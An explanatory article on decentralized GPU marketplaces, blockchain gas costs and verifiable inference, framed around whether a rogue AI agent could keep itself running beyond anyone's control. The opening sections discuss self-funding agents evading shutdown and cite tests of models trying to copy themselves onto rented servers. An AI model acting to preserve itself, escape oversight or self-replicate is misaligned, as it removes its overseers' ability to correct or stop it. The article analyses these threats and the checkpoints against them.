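# Decentralized GPU Marketplaces and Why AI Models Do Not Run on Blockchains

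## What would an AI agent need in order to run without anyone's permission?

In a decentralized GPU marketplace, independent owners rent out computers and a blockchain records the orders or the payments. GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips that do most of the arithmetic in modern AI. Networks such as Akash, Golem, Render and Bittensor offer GPUs, or work done on them, in exchange for crypto tokens. These markets have entered debates about AI safety because AI agents can now hold and spend cryptocurrency, and some of the markets advertise computing power to anyone who can pay. A few writers conclude that an agent could keep itself running and nobody would be able to refuse it service or switch it off.

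A blockchain can hold money and small programs that no single party can remove, but it cannot run a useful AI model. The model has to run on an ordinary computer, which someone owns.

### Blockchains, tokens and smart contracts

A blockchain is a public record that many computers keep in identical copies. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) compares it to a bulletin board where posted messages stay up, in an order that everyone agrees on. The messages are transactions, and the computers that check them are validators. Everyone reads the same finalized record, so nobody can spend the same coin twice. Blockchains also have censorship resistance, which means that a valid transaction gets onto the record even when some validators want to keep it off.

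A token is an entry in that record. Allen and colleagues describe owning a bitcoin as being the recipient address in a correctly signed message on the Bitcoin blockchain. The owner spends it by signing another message with a private key, a secret number. Anyone who has the key can spend the bitcoin without giving a name. Bitcoin and ether, the token of the Ethereum blockchain, rise and fall in price, so many buyers and sellers prefer a stablecoin, a token meant to keep the value of a currency, usually the dollar. But Circle and Tether, the companies behind the stablecoins USDC and USDT, are gatekeepers, because they can freeze tokens and do so when sanctions authorities ask.

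A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain and run identically by every validating computer. It can hold its own balance and pay out automatically when someone calls it. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) stresses that in most cases nobody, including the author, can delete or alter a smart contract once it is deployed. The contract is this durable because every validating computer repeats the same work, which also makes it expensive to run. Ethereum and similar chains charge for each step of computation in a unit called gas, and Allen and colleagues estimate that computing on a blockchain costs several orders of magnitude more than in a cloud data center.

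### Models and agents

An AI model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. Inference means running the finished model to produce an output. The developer of an open-weight model, such as the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, publishes the weights so that anyone can download and run them. Customers can use a closed model only through the developer's own service, and the developer can cut them off. To run without anyone's permission, an agent therefore needs open weights or a leaked copy of closed ones.

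An AI agent couples a language model to tools such as a web browser, a command line or a payment account, and pursues a goal over many steps. The model proposes an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as input for the next step. The software and the model are separate programs, and the software needs only a small server. The model needs much more powerful hardware, which the agent's operator can rent directly or use through a company that charges per request to run the model. Here, a rogue agent means one that runs outside the control of any person or organization responsible for it.

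### What a running agent has to have

Five things keep such an agent going: weights, a machine, storage for its state, a network connection, and money to pay for the other four. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write the condition for paying its own way as an inequality:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The left side is the agent's expected revenue over some period, say a week. The right side is its costs over the same period: inference, outside tools and services, rented servers and storage, transaction fees, and money wasted on failed attempts. Only the transaction fees go to a blockchain, and most of the other costs are bills from people who own computers.

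Blockchains meet an agent's need for money better than its other needs. An agent has no legal identity with which to open a bank account, but it can generate a private key in a moment, and whoever holds the key controls the funds. The sums need not be large. Qu and colleagues cite the developer MiniMax's report that its M2.5 model costs about one dollar an hour to run in certain configurations, which comes to $168 a week. They also cite an agent that earned about $200 in one week from more than 2,000 automatically written blog posts. The comparison is loose because the figures come from different systems, and a larger model would cost more. An agent can also spend cryptocurrency only where sellers accept it. The inference reseller OpenRouter does, and a payment standard named x402 lets websites charge software directly, mostly in stablecoins.

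Storing a large model's weights on a blockchain is impractical. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-R1 takes up about 671 gigabytes, and every full copy of the chain would have to include all of it. A blockchain can easily store a hash of the weights file, which is a short fingerprint, commonly 32 bytes long, that changes if anyone alters the file, but the file itself has to come from somewhere else. Allen and colleagues think this is a sensible use of the technology, since a user who downloads an open-weight model can check the file against the published hash.

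An agent also needs somewhere to store its state, which is whatever it must keep in order to resume work after an interruption: notes, task history, files, passwords and keys. A few lines of text can go on a blockchain and will stay there, but large files won't fit, and secrets of any size are hard to keep there because the record is public by default. An agent could encrypt its notes before posting them, but it would then need a safe place off the chain for the key. Storage networks such as Filecoin can hold large files because they pay people to contribute disk drives, but the agent then depends on hardware that somebody owns.

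The agent and the blockchain's validators both depend on internet providers for their network connections. A smart contract cannot load a web page by itself, so it relies on an oracle, a service that brings outside data onto the chain.

The agent also needs a machine to run on, and a blockchain cannot replace it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) gives a deliberately narrow list of what blockchains can do for agents, including programmable payments, persistent identifiers, auditable records and contracts that build on one another. The list does not include computing time for a language model. A blockchain can record that an agent paid for a GPU, but running the model still requires a physical GPU in a building with electricity.

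An AI agent with its own wallet can pay without a human approving each purchase, but whoever administers its server can still turn it off. Qu and colleagues observe that even an agent that fully covers its own costs will stop if it depends on one host and that host is shut down. Advocates of "agentic wallets" sometimes call an agent autonomous because it has its own wallet. Allen and colleagues trace this confusion to two uses of the word. In AI, an autonomous system acts on its own perception and learning without following a fixed script. In crypto, an autonomous program is one that outsiders cannot tamper with or shut down. Present agents have a good deal of autonomy in the AI sense, but a wallet does not give them the protection that smart contracts have.

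### The ledger, the market and the machine

Much of the confusion in this subject comes from calling a whole network "decentralized" when the word may describe only one of its three layers, which are the ledger, the market and the machine. The ledger records the deal and usually moves the payment. The market is the software and rules through which a buyer finds a provider and agrees on a lease. The machine is the physical computer that runs the buyer's workload, and the provider is the person or company that supplies it.

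*Are you a DePIN?* (Andrew and Ballandies, 2025) makes a similar distinction in trying to define decentralized physical infrastructure networks, the industry's term for projects that pay people in tokens to contribute hardware. It describes such a network as a platform with three sides (supply, service and demand) and compares it to Uber, where the drivers own the cars but other people run the service. Akash fits this definition, but Bitcoin does not, because the miners who supply the hardware also make up the platform.

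Every Bitcoin miner does the same job on the same record, so losing one doesn't affect users. A lease on Akash, by contrast, puts a particular workload on a particular provider's computer. Andrew and Ballandies class Akash's machines as interchangeable, which is true for a customer shopping for a replacement, but the other providers do not hold a running copy of the customer's job. If the provider shuts down the machine, the job stops, even though the ledger still shows a valid record of the lease.

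Akash is now demonstrating that a marketplace can change its ledger and keep the rest, without anyone having to move a GPU. *Akash Network Is Moving Its AI Cloud From Its Own Blockchain* (Daodu, 2026) reports that the network's token holders voted in November 2026 to leave its original chain for Solana, another public blockchain. Akash (2026) presented the move as bringing an established marketplace to a new chain. A machine-written news item, Basis Desk's *Akash Network Approves 24-Month Migration to Solana* (2026), gives the schedule as 24 months, so the work has barely begun.

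A marketplace can also be running but have few GPUs to rent. For *Akash Network*, a review of the service for a rating of GPU clouds, Nanos, Nishball and Patel tried to rent one H200, an Nvidia data-center chip. The ledger and ordering system were in place throughout, but the reviewers could get neither an H200 nor the older H100, and their requests for less powerful cards waited hours for bids.

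An agent that can pay for computation in cryptocurrency may still depend on a company's permission. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a speculative design for agents that outlive their owners, asserts that anyone, even a smart contract, can already buy computation without an account and without the consent of any company or jurisdiction. One of its examples is Venice.ai, which sells inference on open-weight models for cryptocurrency. But Venice is itself a company, and Horn's *Akash Accelerate '24*, an account of Akash's 2024 conference, lists its chief operating officer among the panelists. A court can find Venice, and although the company currently chooses not to question buyers, it could change its terms without any change to the ledger.

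### Why open access is in dispute

The people who build these networks set out to widen access to computing, not to shelter rogue agents. In Blockworks' *Cloud computing is operated by an anti-competitive oligopoly, says Osuri*, Akash founder Greg Osuri complains of uncontrollable costs and opaque practices among the few companies that dominate cloud computing, and says he wants an open layer in which users have some ownership. In another interview with Blockworks, he described the offer as "permissionless access to a cloud-capable computer," meaning that a developer can deploy an application without applying to anyone first. Horn adds that startups can try ideas that a large provider's policies might exclude, and that university researchers can use GPUs they could not otherwise afford. Osuri's abstract for a 2025 talk at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, also says that a marketplace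 can use scattered hardware efficiently and ease the pressure on energy supplies.

The argument about gatekeepers is the strongest of these because it holds even if the networks are no better at anything. A customer who relies on three or four large companies depends on their goodwill, and some customers have good reasons to avoid that. The evidence for lower prices is limited. Horn reports that Passage, which hosts virtual worlds, cut its hosting costs by 70 percent, but that is a customer story on the seller's own website. Allen and colleagues expect small jobs, including inference, to be cheaper on such networks, but find too little independent measurement to say more. The networks also offer only partial privacy. Renters can withhold their names from the provider, but a machine's owner can ordinarily inspect whatever runs on it unless the chip has special protections.

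Other people want to keep computing power away from agents that nobody controls, and their model is the banking system. Marino and Juels describe how governments use banks as a checkpoint. Banks must verify their customers' identities (known as KYC, for "know your customer") and can then halt payments to or from dangerous customers. Blockchain transfers bypass that checkpoint, but control is still possible where people exchange tokens for dollars, goods or services. By that description, a GPU marketplace is one of those places, because people there exchange tokens for machine time.

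Qu and colleagues suggest measures of this kind for agents that sustain themselves, such as watching for unusual patterns of automated purchasing and requiring proof that a human is involved. They expect these controls to make such agents rarer but doubt that the controls would eliminate them. All of these measures require a seller who can check customers and is willing to refuse them. There is some evidence that checking customers hinders agents. Allen and colleagues cite tests by Black and colleagues in which earlier models completed many of the steps of copying themselves onto outside servers, including renting cloud machines, but could not complete the whole sequence. Identity verification was one of the steps that gave them particular trouble.

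## Why can a language model not run inside a smart contract?

A language model needs billions of steps to produce a single word, and on a blockchain every validating computer would have to repeat them. Based on Ethereum's public gas charges, even a small model would use the whole chain's capacity for hours to produce each word.

### How Ethereum meters a program

A smart contract on Ethereum is a list of instructions for the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM), a standard computer that exists only in software. Each node, meaning a computer that keeps a copy of the chain and checks new blocks, runs its own EVM. To use a contract, a person sends a transaction that states how much gas it may use and the price they will pay per unit. The node assembling the next block runs the contract's instructions and deducts a fixed amount of gas for each one, such as 3 for an addition and 5 for a multiplication.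 If the gas runs out, the program stops and the EVM undoes its changes, but the sender still pays. The other nodes then repeat the instructions from the same starting point, and any node that gets a different result rejects the block.

The nodes need metering because there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever finish, and without a meter a single endless loop could freeze every node.

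Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, and the transactions in a block can use at most 60 million gas between them, according to Chainstack, a company that sells access to blockchain nodes. That is an average of 5 million gas a second, shared by all of Ethereum's users. The Fusaka upgrade, which the Ethereum Foundation's *Fusaka Mainnet Announcement* (2025) scheduled for December 3, 2025, also limits each transaction to 16,777,216 gas (2 to the power of 24). Rebuffo and Wahrstätter (2024) proposed this limit in *EIP-7825* because one transaction could use up an entire block, which made blocks slow to verify and gave attackers a way to disrupt the network. Wahrstätter (2025) adds in *Fusaka Update* that smaller transactions will make it easier for nodes to process several at once.

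The next upgrade, Glamsterdam, should make much larger blocks possible. Developers are aiming for 200 million gas per block and are trying the upgrade on test networks, practice versions of Ethereum whose coins have no value. Chowdhary (2026), in *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15*, reports that it went live on one of these, Sepolia, on October 6. It was due on a second, Hoodi, on October 26, but the developers postponed it to investigate whether new charges for storing data would interfere with existing contracts. Security reviews found roughly 200 issues, none critical, and on November 26 the developers decided to go ahead without changing the design. Hoodi should now switch over on December 15, when its block limit will rise to 200 million gas. Ethereum's main network has no date yet, and the upgrade will not impose the higher limit there. Validators set the limit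 themselves, according to the crypto news site The Defiant, and may or may not adopt the 200 million target.

### One token of text, counted in gas

Language models write in tokens. In this sense a token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one, and has nothing to do with crypto tokens. To produce the next token, a model multiplies each of its weights by a number derived from the text so far and adds the product to a running total. A model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, therefore needs about 8 billion multiply-and-add steps per token. (It needs further steps to relate the new token to earlier ones, which this estimate leaves out.) At Ethereum's prices for the arithmetic alone, that comes to:

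8,000,000,000 × (5 + 3) = 64 billion gas

Generating one token would fill about 3,800 transactions of the largest permitted size, or 1,067 entire blocks. This would take 3.6 hours, during which nobody else could use Ethereum. An answer of 500 tokens, which is less than a page, would take 74 days.

The price in dollars depends heavily on the day. People quote gas prices in gwei, or billionths of an ether. On December 3, 2026, the price ticker on Basis Desk's *Ethereum Devs Set Glamsterdam Hoodi Fork for Dec. 15* (2026) showed gas at 6.7 gwei and ether at $1,559, so one token of text would have cost 429 ether, or about $668,000. Four weeks earlier, the ticker on Basis Desk's *Ethereum Delays Glamsterdam Upgrade on Hoodi* (2026) showed gas at 0.16 gwei and ether at $2,234, for a cost of about $23,000. In the spring, when Etherscan's *Ethereum Gas Tracker* showed gas at 0.039 gwei, the same token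 would have cost about $5,100.

All of these prices would rise during the calculation, which would fill more than a thousand blocks. Ethereum raises its base fee by up to an eighth after each full block, so a buyer who filled consecutive blocks would double the fee about every six blocks.

Generating one token of text with a language model on Ethereum uses as much gas as three million basic transfers. *Building on Ethereum in 2026* (2026), a guide for developers, says the idea that Ethereum is too expensive for most applications is out of date. That is fair for payments, since a basic transfer uses 21,000 gas and cost less than a cent in early May.

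A block limit of 200 million gas would cut the time per token to 320 blocks, or 64 minutes. Each token would still use the same amount of gas, because *EIP-8007* (Silva and Dietrichs, 2025), which lists the changes to gas charges planned for Glamsterdam, includes none for arithmetic. The price of gas might fall as the supply grows. Glamsterdam also prepares nodes to run unrelated transactions in parallel, which suits some of a model's arithmetic, but the block limit applies to the total gas used by all transactions, including those run in parallel.

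A programmer could reduce the cost by packing several small numbers into one large one. The EVM works on words of 256 bits, far more than a model's weights need, and it charges the same for a multiplication whether the numbers are large or small. In decimal, for example, 3 and 7 can be packed as 3,007. Multiplying that by 5 gives 15,035, which contains both products, 15 and 35. The gaps between the packed numbers have to be wide enough that the results do not overlap. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers gives a result of up to 16 bits, and adding up several thousand such results takes another 12 to 14 bits. With 32 bits for each, eight fit in a word, so packing could cut the cost by a factor of about eight, before counting the extra work of handling negative numbers and unpacking the results. Even with sixteen to a word, which would require much coarser numbers, one token would still take 67 full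 blocks.

Real contracts also do more than multiply and add. *On-Chain Decentralized Learning and Cost-Effective Inference for DeFi Attack Mitigation* (Alhaidari, Palanisamy and Krishnamurthy, 2025) presents small machine-learning models that run as smart contracts, and reports that each multiply-and-add step uses 124 gas. Fetching the weight from the contract's storage uses 100 of that. The rest covers reading the input, multiplying and adding, a division that keeps the numbers to scale, and running the loop. At that rate, an 8-billion-parameter model would need nearly a trillion gas per token.

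| Assumption | Gas per token | Time at 60 million gas per block | Time at 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication and addition only | 64 billion | 3.6 hours | 64 minutes |
| The same, with eight numbers per word | 8 billion | 27 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 124 gas per step (Alhaidari and colleagues) | 992 billion | 55 hours | 16.5 hours |

These figures leave out the gas needed to save intermediate results. The transaction cap forces the calculation to be spread over thousands of transactions, and a contract's working memory disappears at the end of each one, so those results have to go into permanent storage. Writing to an empty 32-byte storage slot uses at least 20,000 gas. A model of this size typically passes about 4,096 numbers from one layer to the next. At eight numbers to a slot, saving them for the first time would use more than 10 million gas, well over half of what a transaction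 may use. Later saves to the same slots use less gas.

### Storing the weights

All of this assumes that the weights are already on the chain. At half a byte per weight, a common degree of compression, the 8-billion-parameter model takes up 4 gigabytes. Contract code is the cheapest place to keep them, at 200 gas per byte, against about 625 gas per byte in ordinary contract storage. The calculation is short:

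4,000,000,000 × 200 = 800 billion gas

Storing the weights would fill 13,333 blocks, or 44 hours of the whole chain, and cost about $8.4 million at December 3 prices. The weights would also have to be split across about 163,000 contracts, because Ethereum limits each contract to 24,576 bytes of code. According to a calculation posted in the discussion of *EIP-7830* (2024), another proposal on contract size, deploying one full-sized contract uses about 5.4 million gas, including other charges. At that rate, a transaction can deploy at most three contracts, and the total rises to about 880 billion gas.

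The Glamsterdam upgrade would allow larger contracts but make storing code much more expensive. *EIP-7954* (Rebuffo and Adams, 2025), which Ethereum Improvement Proposals lists among the changes scheduled for Glamsterdam, proposes raising the maximum contract size to 65,536 bytes. This would reduce the number of contracts needed to hold the same weights to about 61,000. The transaction cap would also count only computation, so it would no longer prevent large deployments. But Silva and Dietrichs list an increase in the price of storing code from 200 to 1,530 gas per byte, which would bring the total for these weights to 6.1 trillion gas.

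*Glamsterdam*, the guide to the upgrade on Ethereum's website, explains that the fee is increasing because it has been too low to reflect the burden of storing such data, which every node must keep indefinitely. The designers chose the new price to hold the growth of this data to 120 gibibytes a year across the entire network. One small language model would use up about eleven days of that allowance, and a large model like DeepSeek-R1, at 671 gigabytes, would use up more than five years of it.

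Reading the weights back also costs gas. A contract pays 2,600 gas the first time it opens another contract in a transaction. A model uses all of its weights for every token, so the contract running it would have to open all 163,000 storage contracts per token, at a cost of 423 million gas. That would fill about seven blocks, not counting the gas for copying the weights and doing the multiplications.

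### Whole numbers and identical results

Nodes can agree on a block only if they all compute exactly the same result, which the arithmetic in most AI models does not guarantee. These models use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. If a computer keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101. A GPU divides a long sum among many small processors, and different chips and software may combine the parts in different orders. Someone chatting with a model would rarely notice, but on a blockchain, a difference in the last digit would lead some nodes to reject a block that others accept.

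The EVM avoids the problem by working only with whole numbers, because whole-number arithmetic gives the same answer on every machine. Programmers who need fractions use fixed-point arithmetic, which means multiplying every number by a large constant, called the scale, and dividing it out later. With a scale of one million, 0.25 becomes 250,000 and 0.5 becomes 500,000. Their product is 125 billion, and dividing by the scale gives 125,000, which stands for 0.125.

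But the on-chain answer can differ from the original model's. In one earlier project that Alhaidari and colleagues discuss, a model was 86 percent accurate in ordinary software and 81 percent on the chain. They avoided such losses in their own models by using a large enough scale. The loss of precision shrank as they raised the scale and disappeared in every model they tested once the scale reached 10 to the power of 12. They also used Z3, a program that proves logical statements automatically, to show that the on-chain and off-chain versions of each model agree on every possible input.

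Scales that large are hard to combine with packing, because a trillion alone takes up 40 bits. A language model can work with much less precision, and developers routinely compress weights to eight or four bits. A model built for whole numbers could produce the same result on every node, but it would still need whole-number substitutes for functions such as exponentials, which language models use in every layer. Alhaidari and colleagues could leave out the exponential in their simplest classifier because they needed only a yes-or-no answer. These constraints mean more work for the programmer and more gas, but unlike the number of steps, they do not rule out a language model.

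### What does fit

The models that do run on Ethereum are tiny, but they can still be useful. Alhaidari and colleagues trained models to help smart contracts recognize attacks on decentralized finance, the lending and trading services that run on such contracts. They collected 298 attacks from 2020 to 2025, with combined losses of more than $3.7 billion. Each model uses seven facts about a transaction, such as who sent it and which function it calls, to classify it as an attack or normal. The models were trained on older attacks and tested on newer ones, and one of the neural networks classified 90 percent of the test transactions correctly. A contract with such a model inside can reject a suspicious transaction without waiting for a warning from an outside service.

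In a local simulation of Ethereum, apart from a decision tree, the simplest of these classifiers used 57,603 gas per decision, and a mid-sized neural network used 506,397. The most demanding model used 1.13 million, still under 2 percent of a block's gas limit. Putting the models on the chain took between 0.4 and 4.4 million gas. The researchers trained the models on a layer 2 network, a cheaper chain built on top of Ethereum, and copied only the finished weights to Ethereum.

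By the paper's formula, the network that used 506,397 gas performs only about 160 multiply-and-add steps. An 8-billion-parameter language model performs 50 million times as many for each token. The formula also gives about 21,000 gas for that network, but the measured figure was some 24 times higher. Part of the gap probably comes from fixed charges on every transaction and the higher gas charge for reading stored data for the first time. The fixed charges would matter less in a bigger model, but the comparison suggests that the estimate of 64 billion gas per token is much too low.

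Alhaidari and colleagues cite an earlier design that needed 73.7 million gas for deployment alone, which they note was more than twice the block limit of about 30 million. The limit has since doubled, but the design would still be too big for one block. Deploying it would also take more than four times the gas allowed in a single transaction, so its developers would have to split it up.

At 8 gas per multiply-and-add step, a transaction of the maximum size can run about 2.1 million steps. At 124 gas per step, it can run about 135,000. Either limit is high enough for a handwritten-digit classifier but far too low for a model that could plan an agent's next action.

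### Free calls run on one server

A user can run an Ethereum contract without paying gas by sending a node a read-only request called eth_call instead of a transaction. The node runs the contract on its own copy of the chain, returns the answer and discards any changes. No other node repeats the work. Wahrstätter notes that the cap on transactions does not change the limits for these calls, which node operators can set themselves.

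Alhaidari and colleagues also offer their classifiers in this form, so that wallets can warn users about a suspicious transaction before they sign it. Their test node took 68 milliseconds to classify one transaction and classified about eleven per second in longer runs. They describe the cost as zero, which is true for the user, but whoever runs the node pays for the hardware and electricity.

Anyone running a language model this way would still have to put the weights on the chain first. Silva and Dietrichs say nodes should reach 100 million gas per second for Glamsterdam. At that speed, a token that uses 64 billion gas would take 640 seconds, or nearly eleven minutes. The same server could run the same model far faster as an ordinary program.

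Free calls also lack the protection that people want from a blockchain. The operator can refuse a request, limit its size or switch the server off. Alhaidari and colleagues call the results tamper-resistant because every node runs the same code, but no other node checks the answer to a free call, so a dishonest operator can return a false one. Users can guard against this only by running a node themselves or comparing answers from several. The answer also stays off the chain until someone sends it there in a transaction. An agent that relied on free calls would depend on the server's operator much as it would on any other hosting company.

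### Is the gas limit the real obstacle?

Validators can vote to change the gas limit, and they have done so several times. Rebuffo and Wahrstätter described blocks of 30 to 40 million gas as typical in late 2024, and the limit has since reached 60 million. Producing one token per second from an 8-billion-parameter model would require a limit of 768 billion gas per block, 12,800 times the present level.

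Ethereum's gas limit is kept low so that every node can keep up. Nodes currently have about two seconds to pass a new block around and run its transactions, according to the guide to Glamsterdam, an upgrade that should extend this time to about nine seconds. Chainstack warns that raising the limit without changing how nodes check blocks would force slower machines out of sync or off the network. Ethereum's developers want people to be able to run a node at home on affordable hardware, and that aim restricts the limit more than any rule in the software does.

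Part of the cost arises because the EVM is inefficient at this kind of arithmetic. Ethereum already has built-in functions for some demanding cryptographic calculations, and in principle developers could add one for the matrix multiplications in AI models, priced far below 8 gas per step. Nodes could then run the arithmetic on GPUs. This would remove most of the inefficiency in the calculations above, and it is the strongest argument for running models on a chain.

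To run a language model inside a smart contract, every node would need a suitable GPU and a copy of the weights, and every node would have to repeat every request. If 5,000 nodes check the chain, 5,000 GPUs would do the work of one, and someone would have to pay for all of them. A second model would double the load on every machine, and adding nodes would not increase capacity because each new node would repeat the same work. Most people who run nodes at home would drop out. The chain would then depend on fewer data centers, which a government or a hosting company could shut down more easily.

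Replication is the underlying constraint, and the gas limit mostly reflects how much repeated work the slowest nodes can handle. A classifier with a few hundred steps is small enough for every node to run, but a language model is not. Faster chains, cryptographic proofs and protected chips are attempts to get around this, mostly by having fewer computers do the heavy computation.

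## Do faster chains, proofs or protected chips remove the limit?

The Internet Computer, a blockchain built to host whole applications, can run a language model inside a smart contract, but only a small one. Other projects run the model on an ordinary computer, usually one with a GPU, and have the blockchain check its answer. The check can be a waiting period in which anyone may dispute the answer, a cryptographic proof, or a signature from a protected chip. These checks help people decide whether to trust an answer, but they don't keep the computer running.

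### A blockchain with room for small models

The Internet Computer splits its nodes into groups called subnets, and each smart contract (called a canister) runs on only one subnet. Internet Computer's *Network statistics* lists 1,633 machines and 37 subnets. Researchers have used one subnet with 13 nodes for language models, so 13 machines repeat the work, compared with thousands on Ethereum.

A call that changes a canister's data can use up to 40 billion instructions, according to Internet Computer's *resource limits*. The network aims to execute 2 billion instructions per second on each processor thread, so a call of the maximum size takes about 20 seconds. Aerni, Fluck and Becker, in *On-chain LLM inference under instruction budgets, measured live on ICP mainnet*, give a formula for how much text a model can produce in one call:

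tokens per call ≈ B / (α × 2P)

B is the budget of 40 billion instructions, and P is the number of parameters. The formula doubles P because each parameter requires a multiplication and an addition. α is the average number of instructions the software uses for each of those operations, which came to about 1.53 across 11 models. A model with 500 million parameters should therefore produce about 26 tokens per call. The researchers measured 29 with Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a model of that size.

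Much of this speed comes from better software. The same model had produced only 10 tokens per call on llama_cpp_canister, an existing program for running models in canisters, because the program lacked fast routines for the model's number format. The program's maintainer then updated it and got 28 tokens per call. At that rate, a 500-token answer takes 18 calls, or about six minutes. On Ethereum, generating the same answer with the same model would fill every block for more than four days. Aerni and colleagues also got byte-identical output from their most compressed models on every subnet they tried, so rounding differences need not stop nodes from agreeing on an answer.

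By the formula, a model with 13 billion parameters would produce about one token per call. That is enough because, as *Llama.cpp on the Internet Computer* points out, a program can spread an answer over many calls. But a canister has only 4 to 6 gibibytes of working memory, and Aerni and colleagues found that memory limits now stop larger models before the instruction limit does. The largest model they describe has 3.9 billion parameters, each restricted to −1, 0 or 1 to save space. At the efficiency they measured, it would produce about five tokens per call.

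Larger models have to be split up. The forum post *Llama 3 8b is running on-chain!* describes how one developer ran Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, across 34 canisters. The software directory Ecosyste.ms dates the code to July 2024. Each token cost about 26 cents, or $260,000 per million tokens, when OpenAI charged $15 per million for GPT-4o output. The developer reported a delay of 200 seconds, later about 100, and kept the model closed to the public because of the cost. Loading the weights cost about $50 at the post's exchange rate, which the developer thought very expensive, though Ethereum would charge millions of dollars.

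DFINITY, the foundation that develops the Internet Computer, decided to run larger models elsewhere. In *Introducing the LLM Canister*, its staff estimated that even an improved canister could run only models of around 1 billion parameters. They built a service that passes prompts from canisters to "AI workers," servers that DFINITY manages. In later replies there, they described the worker as off-chain and limited to models from the reseller OpenRouter. The Internet Computer's official documentation, *AI inference*, instead lists the service as running on the network's own nodes. The staff's account is more detailed and probably more reliable. If it is correct, applications using the service depend on both DFINITY and OpenRouter.

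The network's node operators are easy to identify. According to Internet Computer's *Node Provider Self-declaration* (2026), applicants must publish their identity, with documents to prove it, and acknowledge that they may be liable for damages. The network's token holders then vote on each application. The network has 94 operators and is not currently admitting more.

A canister is still harder to stop than a program on one server, because a 13-node subnet keeps working if up to four nodes fail. So a small model in a canister has some of the durability of a smart contract. But few people could use such models at once. Each subnet has four threads for calls that change data, so the whole network could run about 148 copies of the 500-million-parameter model if it did nothing else, and each copy would produce one or two tokens per second.

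Solana gets its speed partly by expecting validators to run powerful servers, but every validator still repeats every transaction, and the network limits the computation in each one. In rollups such as Arbitrum and Optimism, an operator executes transactions on its own server and posts the results to Ethereum, which accepts them unless someone proves an error. Allen and colleagues explain that this design suits payments better than AI models because the software updates a cryptographic record of the computer's memory every time a program writes to it, and a language model writes to memory constantly.

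### Posting an answer and waiting for objections

*opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) adapts the rollup design to AI models. A user requests a task, and a server called the submitter runs the model on ordinary hardware, posts the answer on the blockchain and puts down a deposit. Other participants, called verifiers, can run the same model on the same input. If nobody objects during a set challenge period, the smart contract accepts the answer. A verifier who gets a different result can also put down a deposit and start a dispute.

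The contract cannot rerun the model to settle the dispute, so the two sides first locate their disagreement. Each side summarizes the state of the computer's memory at the midpoint of the computation as a short hash, and they compare the two. If the hashes match, the disagreement arose in the second half, and otherwise it arose in the first. They repeat this within that half, and in 40 rounds they can narrow a computation of a trillion steps to a single instruction. The contract executes that instruction to determine which side was wrong and takes that side's deposit.

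This adds little work as long as nobody disputes the answer. Conway and colleagues prepare two versions of each model: a fast one for normal use, which can run on a GPU, and a slow one for a simple virtual machine whose steps a contract can check. Both avoid rounding differences between computers, so honest participants should always agree. The virtual machine can address only 4 gibibytes of memory, while the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model takes up about 26 gigabytes. The researchers therefore narrow the dispute to one part of the calculation before using the slow version, and load only the data that part needs. This lets them handle the model on a PC with 32 gigabytes of memory and no GPU.

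Allen and colleagues doubt that the method scales well, because the slow version still updates its record of memory at every write and cannot use parallel hardware. They also describe a newer system, TAO, that lets everyone use ordinary GPU software. TAO accepts small rounding differences within limits measured in advance for each operation, and settles disputes over a single operation by calculation or committee vote.

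The main drawback is the wait. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) gives the typical challenge period as seven days, so a contract making ten decisions in sequence, each relying on a final answer to the one before, would need ten weeks. An agent could act sooner outside the blockchain, but only on answers that someone might still overturn.

The scheme also needs at least one honest verifier to catch false answers, and that verifier must have the weights, the input and a computer that can run the model. If submitters are always honest, verifiers spend money on checking and never win a deposit, so they may stop, and then cheating becomes safe. Conway and colleagues call this the "verifier dilemma" and propose incentives to address it. Because verifiers must see the prompt, the method is poorly suited to private data.

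### Proving that a model ran

With a zero-knowledge proof, a contract can accept an answer as soon as it has checked the proof, and nobody has to rerun the model. In the process Allen and colleagues describe, the model's owner first commits to the weights by publishing a short fingerprint that fixes them without revealing them. A server then runs the model and produces a proof that its answer follows from those weights and the given input. Anyone can verify the proof against the fingerprint, usually with far less computation than running the model. The proof can keep the weights and the input secret.

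A much older test by the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds shows why checking can be much easier than computing. Suppose a server multiplies two tables of numbers, A and B, and reports the result as a third table, C. If each table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the usual method of computing C takes a billion multiplications. To check C, one can choose a list r of 1,000 random numbers, multiply B by r, multiply A by the result, and see whether this equals C times r. That takes three million multiplications, and a wrong C would almost certainly fail. Modern proofs use a related technique called sumcheck for the multiplications in a language model, and lookup tables for functions such as exponentials.

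The server that produces the proof has much more work to do, because the proof must account for every intermediate number in the calculation. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) counts about 600 billion such numbers when a model with 32 billion parameters processes a text of 16,384 tokens.

Proving has become much faster in two years. In 2024, Conway and colleagues cited a proof that took about 80 minutes for a model with 1 million parameters, and they expected a 7-billion-parameter model to need terabytes or even petabytes of memory. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed 2,646 seconds per token for a model of that size, and zkLLM, which took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model after spending 986 seconds on the commitment. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports much shorter times for zkLLM with a smaller model, and Solberg's system handles a larger one.

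| System and model | Tokens | Proving time | Compared with plain inference | Memory | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 7 billion parameters | 1,024 | 33.6 seconds | 341 times as long | 21.2 GB on the GPU | *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* |
| zkLLM, 7 billion parameters | 2,048 | 47.8 seconds | 249 times as long | 29.3 GB on the GPU | *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* |
| Sable, 32 billion parameters | 4,096 | 92.5 seconds | 41 to 50 times as long | Up to 188 GB in the host computer | Solberg |
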